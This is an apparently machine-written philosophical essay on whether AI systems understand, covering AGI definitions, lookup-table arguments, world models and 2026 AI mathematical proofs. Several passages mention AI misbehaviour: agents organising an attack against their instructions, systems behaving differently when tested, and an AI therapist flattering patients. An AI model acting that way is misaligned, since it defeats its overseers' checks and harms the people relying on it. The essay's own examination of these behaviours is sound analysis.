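In 2019 François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can buy skill with more data or by programming in the answers. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differed from that practice. Leaving out some details, his measure for each task is

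skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

which one then averages over the tasks. For example, suppose a German speaker and a Japanese speaker both learn Dutch equally well from the same lessons. The Japanese speaker has learned more efficiently, because German already provides much of the vocabulary and grammar.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to require little prior knowledge and to give every solver only a few examples. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set that people find easy. The best models that Beger and colleagues tested in 2026 solved most puzzles in another set. Chollet's definition requires more than these scores, because they do not show how much a model practised on similar puzzles during training.

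### Would the lookup-table machine be AGI?

Block's machine could converse for only an hour, which is too short for most jobs. But if we ignore physical limits, we can imagine a larger version that controls a robot for years by looking up a suitable action for every possible sequence of sights and sounds. The table below applies each definition to this larger machine.

| Definition | What it measures | Closest account of understanding | Would the enlarged machine qualify? |
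|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output, across paid work | None closely | Yes |
| Levels of AGI | Output and breadth; learning counts as one more task | Ability-based, such as Hills's or Woodward's | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Output on ten human abilities | Ability-based | Yes, though it might lose points for speed |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Ability-based, especially Woodward's | Yes, it would score as high as any system that acted the same way |
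| Chollet | Efficiency of learning | Partly ability-based, partly like Wilkenfeld's | No |

None of these definitions requires a particular inner process. Legg and Hutter treat an agent as a rule for choosing what to do next, given everything that has happened so far, and such a rule can be written as a table. Like Wilkenfeld, they use description length, but they use it to measure the simplicity of the environment, whereas Wilkenfeld's account concerns how compactly the system itself represents what it understands.

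Chollet's definition excludes the machine because its programmers supplied every answer in advance, so it learns nothing. To apply the definition, one must know what a system started with and what it practised on. Evidence about training history may be enough for this, even without evidence about the learned mechanism, but behaviour during the test is not.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) restricts the definition differently. It defines AGI only by a system's inputs and outputs, but always relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of success and a budget for resources such as memory. An enormous lookup table would exceed any realistic memory budget. Whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on the mix of tasks. If the pass mark is 90% and a system succeeds on 90.5% of tasks, replacing 1% of the tasks, all ones it passes, with ones it fails would lower its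 score to 89.5%.

Majumdar also argues that no program could examine the code of every possible agent and correctly decide whether each one is AGI. This follows from a general limit on what programs can work out about other programs' behaviour. Researchers may still be able to settle the question for a particular system, but having all of its code does not guarantee an answer, even when AGI is defined only by what a system does.

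The same machine can count as AGI under one definition but not another. Aguilera Briones considered the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on performance supported the claim. Definitions like those of Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet did not, and the claim could not be assessed under an economic definition without evidence about how much labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other people might classify the definitions differently.

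### One without the other

On some of the accounts discussed earlier, a system could qualify as AGI without understanding anything. Zagzebski requires awareness of one's own understanding, and a machine might do most paid work without being aware of anything. The enlarged lookup-table machine would also lack understanding on a model-based account. AGI without understanding is less likely on ability-based accounts, because a machine that could do the work of most doctors, teachers and engineers would have to answer many "what if?" questions and give good explanations, which is what Woodward and Hills look for.

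Even so, general ability does not guarantee understanding of each subject. In the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues that language models judge cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes decide for political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions cannot learn those reasons. Another contributor replies that this would be ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. If so, a generally intelligent system might still fail to understand how courts work. Leiter's argument is less convincing if the model was also trained on work by historians, journalists and retired judges who discuss those reasons.

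A system can also understand a subject without being AGI. A deaf and blind lawyer could score at most 80% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but might understand contract law better than nearly everyone who scored higher. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses what Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below human ability in others. Such a system might understand number theory but be unable to plan a holiday. Failing to qualify as AGI would count against its understanding of number theory only if number theory requires the abilities it lacks.

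### The claim that AGI is already here

In their February 2026 commentary, Eddy Keming Chen et al. start from an informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance in each (depth). They do not require a humanlike mind, nor do they require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either.

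Erika Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence in a summary for the University of California. The first is roughly what a Turing test can provide, such as adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They argue that language models have reached the first two.

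Johnson also mentions a 2025 study from the same university in which judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. This adds little to the case because it mainly shows that the model is good at seeming human, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA showed long ago that some people are easily impressed by a chatbot. The evidence from new mathematical and scientific problems is much stronger.

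Eddy Keming Chen et al. answer several familiar objections by separating intelligence from other human traits. They do not require a body, because an alien who spoke to us by radio could be intelligent even if we never saw it move. They also reject the objection that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. This is a good answer if intelligence is what a system can do now, but it does not answer someone who accepts Chollet's definition, on which the faster learner is more intelligent.

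On Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that they define general intelligence by the tasks *humans* can do, but call it biased to include tasks that involve controlling a body. They could reply that moving an arm is not a cognitive task. Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, asks what "cognitive" means. If it means "requiring intelligence", the definition is circular. This problem is manageable for clear cases, since people can agree that algebra is a cognitive task without defining "cognitive", but it is harder for borderline cases such as catching a ball.

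*Turing cycles* (2026) objects more broadly that human intelligence is many interrelated abilities rather than one, so AI may have human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another. This seems right, and it is another reason to prefer "Does S understand T?" to a question about intelligence in general.

The most disputed reply concerns autonomy. Eddy Keming Chen et al. accept that language models do not form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that general intelligence may include forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, which the comparison does not address. A contributor to Leiter Reports adds that an open-ended situation has no preset goal, so a system must be able to decide what is worth doing. This is a reasonable requirement for an independent agent, but less clearly one for understanding,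 since someone who only ever answered other people's questions about the tides could still understand the tides well.

### What does it take to have a world model?

Some critics argue that language models lack a world model and therefore cannot understand anything. Eddy Keming Chen et al. reply that having a world model "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances ...". A model that correctly predicts what will happen to a glass dropped on a pillow instead of a stone floor would, to that extent, have a world model. This requirement is close to Woodward's test for grasping an explanation.

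Other researchers use a stricter meaning. *Beyond World Models* (2025) distinguishes networks that reproduce the causal processes behind their data from those that rely on surface correlations. The Othello experiments fit this meaning better, because changing the model's internal representation of the board changed its moves. A table of good answers to "what if?" questions would meet Eddy Keming Chen et al.'s standard but would not reproduce any causal process. As Ali Hasan notes on Daily Nous, their reply also conflicts with Searle's argument, because Searle would deny that correct answers are enough for understanding.

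Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) partly connect the two meanings in *General agents need world models*. They prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. They also show how to extract that model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a robot will try to open a stiff door ten times, and an experimenter asks it to choose between two goals, succeeding more than a certain number of times or succeeding that many times or fewer. If it chooses "more than six" but not "more than seven", it is acting as though the door opens about seven times in ten. By asking many such questions, the experimenter can reconstruct what the robot expects to happen after each action.

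This is a strong reason to think broad competence requires information about how the world works. But the method uses only the agent's choices, so it would extract the same predictions from a lookup table that made the same choices. The proof therefore supports the claim that a capable agent has a world model in the weaker sense, but does not show how the agent stores or uses that information.

The weaker sense is still demanding if the questions are varied enough. The Manhattan model trained on shortest routes navigated almost perfectly until experimenters forced it to take detours. Because it failed when circumstances changed, the test proposed by Eddy Keming Chen et al. would have ruled it out without anyone examining its internal activity.

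### Same answers, different processes

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of their reply in Nature. They argue that people who say AGI has arrived have weakened the term. Citing Legg and Hutter among others, they say it originally meant robust competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They also argue that developers often train models for well-known benchmarks, so models with high scores may not do as well in real work.

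Their deeper objection is that different processes can produce similar outputs. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they have never seen, but this does not show that they reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into whether a system has abilities such as judgment, error correction and reliable generalisation.

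That conclusion is too strong. Researchers can test error correction by giving a system a faulty proof to fix, and reliable generalisation by changing the problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use failures on altered tasks as evidence against AI, so successes on altered tasks should count as some evidence in its favour. Their appeal to history also weakens this part of their case, because Legg and Hutter's definition depends entirely on behaviour.

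Their best example is a study by Loru and colleagues in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often expressed doubt or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers. Counting only the final labels would hide this difference. But how confident a system sounds is also behaviour, so the example mainly shows the need for more detailed behavioural tests.

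Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claims about what AI cannot do now look much weaker. They dismissed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems partly because some of the problems were obscure. That objection does not apply to the progress Kelly and colleagues mention on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the most famous in mathematics. A sceptic on Leiter Reports went further, claiming that there was no evidence, and no reason to expect any, that language models could produce original proofs. This was wrong even then because, as another contributor pointed out, models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs for new problems.

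The sceptic's reason was that language models only *interpolate*, meaning they fill gaps between examples they have seen. Another contributor replied that the idea of interpolation is hard to apply to models with so many inputs. It is easy to see whether a new case falls between two old ones when there is a single variable, such as temperature, but with thousands of variables nearly every new case lies outside the earlier range in some respect. A more useful question is whether a model has learned a procedure that works on the new case, as the clock-arithmetic networks had.

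Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that language models lack persistent goals and depend heavily on people to set and correct their tasks. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because the agents organised it among themselves and against their instructions, although people had still set the test that the agents were trying to pass.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' criticism that models are inconsistent has held up better, as the results of *Humanity's First Exam* show. They also cite evidence that only a minority of firms report economically meaningful returns from AI. This is relevant to OpenAI's definition but is weak evidence about understanding, because profits also depend on how quickly companies reorganise their work.

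### Using everything we know about a system

Vannacci, who argued that only the human mind is a black box, says in his letter that he would change his mind if shown evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. But no physical system could pass this test if we knew enough about it. People would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists one day explained every human sentence by the activity of neurons. Vannacci is also too confident about how much we already know. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the commentary, tells Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how language models acquired their abilities.

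Feser thinks we know that AI merely simulates intelligence because its methods cannot do anything else. He compares it to stage magic, which we shouldn't take for real magic however convincing it becomes, because we know it is done by sleight of hand and illusion. The comparison assumes what Feser needs to prove, that computation can only imitate intelligence, as sleight of hand can only imitate magic. For some activities, a good enough imitation is the real thing. For example, a robot built to imitate a person sweeping the floor really does sweep it. To show that understanding is different, Feser relies on Searle's claim that programs respond only to the form of symbols, which critics have long disputed.

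The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful objection on Daily Nous. He first points out that a large enough lookup table could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so the definition Eddy Keming Chen et al. use cannot be right. This is Block's argument, and it works against the literal definition. Chen et al. could amend the definition, as Dennett did, to exclude systems that need an impossibly large store.

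Maudlin argues that when we infer that another person is intelligent, we are looking for the best explanation of what they do, and we should use all the information we have. We know that the other person has a human brain and, usually, is not secretly reading answers from a phone. We know that a language model did not grow up or go to school, and that engineers built it. It is therefore not biased to draw different conclusions about a person and a language model that give the same answers.

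He gives the example of fruit in a grocery shop. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. But it wouldn't be enough if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing artificial apples and that the shop might stock them.

Maudlin is right that we should use all the evidence, which is the best reply to Eddy Keming Chen et al.'s claim that we should judge machines as we judge one another. Like Grzankowski, he explains why the same behaviour can justify different conclusions. But his principle doesn't tell us how much each fact should count. For example, the fact that a model never went to school is a reason to ask how it learned mathematics, but hardly a reason to doubt its new proof once a computer has checked it.

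Maudlin also says that the inference would be much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. We might know nothing about what was happening inside such an alien, so he seems to allow that behaviour, together with what we know of a creature's origin, could support an attribution of understanding without direct evidence of its internal workings.

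Another contributor asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever persuade him that a very different system was intelligent, and he answered that output alone could not. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be larger than the visible universe. But whether language models are unintelligent is the question in dispute, and the lookup-table example cannot settle it, because language models do not work by looking up stored conversations. By Maudlin's own principle, we should also consider what researchers have found inside them, such as the intermediate step through Texas between Dallas and Austin.

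## How can a particular claim that an AI system understands be assessed?

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the *local smoothing conjecture*, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus, as ripples do when they reach the centre of a round pool at the same time. The conjecture says, roughly, that very intense focusing cannot last long, so waves are usually much less concentrated than at their peak. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese news report that paraphrases OpenAI's statement, reports that three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension, and its key idea is a specially constructed auxiliary equation.

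Does the system that found this proof understand it? Huili Chen et al. propose five steps for answering such questions:

1. Name the system.
2. Name the target, meaning what the system is supposed to understand.
3. Choose a notion of understanding, based on internal models, abilities or both, and decide whether to add a requirement about history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence fits this notion and covers the whole claim.
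5. State the verdict.

An examiner may have to repeat some steps. If the evidence covers less than the claim, the examiner can go back and name a narrower system or target.

### Which system found the proof?

OpenAI has produced its mathematical results in very different ways. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Most of the 377 results it released on 6 October came from a newer model and needed far less computing, on average about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The examiner has to find out which of these methods the work on local smoothing resembled. If thousands of agents each handled a fragment, perhaps no single agent had the whole argument, and only the group could be said to understand it.

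It also matters whether the system includes a proof checker. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and at each one a program picks at random from ten candidates, only one of which is valid. The chance of getting all 100 right is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If a checker rejects each wrong choice immediately, the program needs at most ten tries per step, or 1,000 in all. Real proofs are much harder to find this way, because most valid steps don't help complete the proof and a checker doesn't identify the ones that do. Still, a model that relies on a checker may be much worse at recognising a sound argument than its finished proofs suggest.

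OpenAI's models produced the local smoothing proof on 18 October and the Lean version the next day. This suggests that the argument came first, though the models could still have used a checker during the search.

The examiner also has to decide how much of the human contribution to count. People chose which results to publish, and the model behind the 6 October release failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Those failures should count in judging how well it understands mathematics in general, but they are no reason to deny that it understands the proofs it found, since mathematicians fail on most open problems too.

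### Understanding the statement, the proof, the reason or the field

The system might be said to understand the conjecture itself, the proof, the reason the theorem is true, or harmonic analysis, the branch of mathematics the theorem belongs to. A computer-checked proof is much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

| Target | What the checked proof shows | A further behavioural test | What evidence from the inside could add |
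|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | The system can work with it in Lean | Pick out a version with a faulty definition | Whether the model represents it in the same way in words and in Lean |
| The proof | Every step is valid | Find an error in an altered version, without Lean | Whether the model keeps track of what each step depends on |
| Why the theorem is true | Very little directly | Say what fails if one assumption is dropped | Whether the model used the idea that its explanation gives |
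| The field | The system can solve at least one hard problem in it | Solve new problems and propose fruitful ones | Whether the same mechanisms work across many problems |

Lean is very reliable at checking proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, called the kernel, checks the logic against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

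But the kernel does not check whether a statement in Lean says what mathematicians meant. Mathematicians have to check that themselves, as Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) notes. If someone accidentally defined "wave" so that only waves of height zero counted, local smoothing would be trivially true and Lean would accept a trivial proof. Before crediting a system with understanding the statement, an examiner should ask who wrote the Lean version and whether the system would detect such a mistake.

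Lean also checks only the code, not the paper that comes with it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match OpenAI's written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution that differs from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would be impressive, but a reader who used the paper to learn how the Lean proof works would still be misled, much like someone who believed Claude's account of how it adds.

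### Choosing what "understands" should mean

Keyon Vafa, who tested the models that gave directions in Manhattan, says in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there is "definitely no consensus" about what it would mean for something to understand. The examiner therefore has to choose a notion of understanding, and should do so before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick one that gives the desired verdict.

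Huili Chen et al. suggest choosing an account of understanding according to what the system is for. If it is a tool, performance may matter most, which favours an ability-based account. If researchers want to learn from the system itself, as they have learned chess strategies from programs, its internal models matter more. History and experience become more important when the system is a companion or a therapist.

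For a theorem prover, an ability-based notion of understanding is a sensible place to start, but it needs adapting. Woodward's test is whether one can say what would have happened if things had been different, and a theorem could not have been false. One can instead ask which assumptions the proof needs and what goes wrong without each of them. Wilkenfeld's idea of compression needs similar care. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up about 17 million lines of Lean. Formal proofs spell out everything, so this length does not show that Claude, which helped to find the proof, lacks a compact grasp of it. A more informative test would be whether Claude can state the main idea in a page and rebuild the rest from that.

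### What mathematicians and philosophers have said

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a *logical* proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an *intelligible* one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, connect with what they know, and use. In the past, nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, but an AI system may be able to. If so, a machine's correct proof is weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. De Toffoli and Duede also mention that William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces contained a major insight even though his proofs were not complete enough. Understanding therefore does not require a finished proof.

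Much of the debate in 2026 has been about whether *people* understand the new proofs. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Readers therefore cannot yet point to a clear explanation as evidence that the system understands. The lack of one does not show that the system understands nothing, since an excellent mathematician can write an unreadable paper.

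Some specialists describe the proofs in ways that do suggest understanding. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating says OpenAI's proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis combines many things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof of a result he had hoped to prove himself. It starts where his 2016 paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that experts in other fields probably know. Recognizing that these techniques fit the problem looks very much like grasping connections. But Yuen found the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque", so it reveals little about how the model came to use them.

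After AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, Terence Tao said in IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* that AI struggles outside the existing literature and is really guessing the next sentence. His claim about the literature is now out of date, because AI results from 2026 include a proof of local smoothing in every dimension, which the literature did not contain.

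In Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, a mathematician objects that mathematics is also about understanding why proofs work and extending them, which includes asking the right questions. The mathematician doubts that current AI models would have known which questions to ask to develop compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. This is a good reason to be cautious about saying that a system understands a whole field, but it has little bearing on whether the system understands the answer to a question someone else asked.

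The philosopher Cheryl Chen, also speaking to the Harvard Gazette, says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. This requirement, like the demand for a body, is hard to apply to understanding waves in seven dimensions, which nobody has experienced.

### Tests that would add something

An examiner can test the system's understanding by asking for an explanation and measuring what someone can do with it. This is better than judging how well the explanation is written, because good writing is no longer a sign of good mathematics, as Tao points out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. For example, the system could explain in two pages why the proof needs its auxiliary equation. Mathematicians who had not seen the proof would then use the explanation to try to reconstruct a missing section, and the examiner would compare their success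 with that of a group given only the theorem.

To test whether the system can generalise, the examiner could ask whether the argument still works for waves on a particular curved surface and, if not, which step fails. The question should be one that nobody has answered in print. Deriving the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about rotating needles, from local smoothing would be much weaker evidence, because mathematicians already knew that local smoothing implies it. A very good explanation of why Kakeya matters would also be weaker evidence, because Tao (2026) has already explained this for a general audience in *Rotating needles in space*.

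An examiner could test whether the system can follow a proof by altering it. The examiner picks 20 passages and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to introduce an error, such as a wrong exponent. The system then has to identify the faulty passages and what else in the proof depends on them. A system that guessed would classify all 20 correctly only about once in a million attempts. If the claim is about the model alone, the model must do this without the proof checker Lean, which would find most of the errors.

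Mechanistic evidence could show whether the model found the proof through the idea it now offers as an explanation. Researchers might look for an internal state that represents the focusing of waves, change it while the model is working on a lemma, and see whether the next steps change as they predicted. This would be far harder than tracing how a model names the capital of Texas, because the proof is much longer and researchers would have to examine the model while it searched for the proof, not just when it was asked about the result afterwards.

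### Reaching a verdict

If understanding is defined by ability, the evidence is already good enough to say that the whole system, including any helper agents and proof checker, understands the proof. Blind search is not a realistic alternative explanation, because a checker cannot suggest a useful new equation. We have less reason to say that a single model inside the system understands *why* local smoothing holds, and should wait for the results of tests like these. Claiming that the system understands harmonic analysis would require still more evidence, because one success is a small sample of the field.

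Someone with a model-based notion of understanding could accept all the same facts and still reserve judgement, even about the proof. The verdict should therefore name the system, what it is said to understand, and the notion of understanding being used, so that people can see where they disagree. It should also not suggest more than was tested. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the kind of intelligence that solves the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

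### When is it worth looking inside?

Evidence about a system's internal workings is hard to get and often uncertain, so it is worth seeking only when it could change a decision. Suppose a program has recommended good doses of a medicine for 500 adults. It might calculate the dose from body weight, or it might have learned a typical dose for each age and sex. If most of the patients were of roughly average weight, the results would fit both methods. A hospital that wants to use the program for children is relying on a claim that goes well beyond the cases tested, and the two methods would give children very different doses.

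Even so, the hospital can enter an imaginary child who weighs 12 kilograms and see what the program recommends, so it does not have to look inside the program yet. Looking inside becomes more valuable when nobody can list the cases that matter or safely test them, for example because the program will be used for patients with rare combinations of illnesses. Huili Chen et al. give this as one reason to examine a system's internal properties, because those properties can support a conclusion about a general ability that a finite set of results cannot.

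More tests of the same kind also help little if the system behaves differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Examiners can likewise make a test of an AI system look like normal use, but a capable system may learn to tell the difference. Researchers could then look for an internal state that tracks whether the system is being tested, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. Finding no such state would be only weak reassurance, because the researchers might have missed it.

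The cost of errors determines how much checking is worth paying for. Imagine a 5% chance that a medical system relies on a dangerous shortcut, which would cause £10 million of harm. An internal inspection costs £200,000 and would detect the shortcut 60% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, the expected saving is

0.05 × 0.6 × £10,000,000 = £300,000

so the inspection is worth its price. If the harm were only £1 million, the saving would be £30,000 and the inspection would be a waste of money. The calculation also changes if a £20,000 set of behavioural tests would catch half of such shortcuts. After those tests, an inspection would save only about £150,000 more, less than it costs. This assumes that the inspection is no better or worse at finding the shortcuts that the tests miss. If it is especially good at finding them, as it might be when a system recognises tests, it could still be worth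 paying for.

### A theorem prover and a therapist

Someone who only wants to know whether local smoothing is true does not need to know whether the system understands anything. Lean has checked the proof, which would be just as valid if the system had found it by luck. Evidence about the model's internals could not make the theorem any more certain.

No tool can check a therapist's advice the way Lean checks a proof. Huili Chen et al. imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One points to its internal states, one to its test results and one to its training and interactions, while the fourth asks whether it experiences anxiety. Like Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, they could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the system understands. The notion of understanding people choose could affect whether they think it acceptable to use the system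 as a therapist, or even to let it prescribe drugs.

An AI therapist might flatter patients by telling them what they want to hear instead of responding to what they need. Both approaches will often produce the same advice, because many patients want advice that is good for them. The advice would differ when, for instance, an anxious patient wants to be told that it is fine never to leave the house. Examiners can test such cases with actors, but a few staged conversations are a small sample of what patients might say over several months, and a mistake could do serious harm before anyone noticed. It would therefore be worth the effort to gather evidence about whether the advice depends on the patient's condition or on the patient's approval.

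That evidence would not help a patient who wants to talk to someone who has also been afraid. Huili Chen et al. cite research on an "artificial empathy paradox", in which empathy from an AI system loses its perceived value once people realise it is artificial. Such a patient would need to know whether the system has ever felt anything, and there is no accepted way to measure that from its behaviour or internals.
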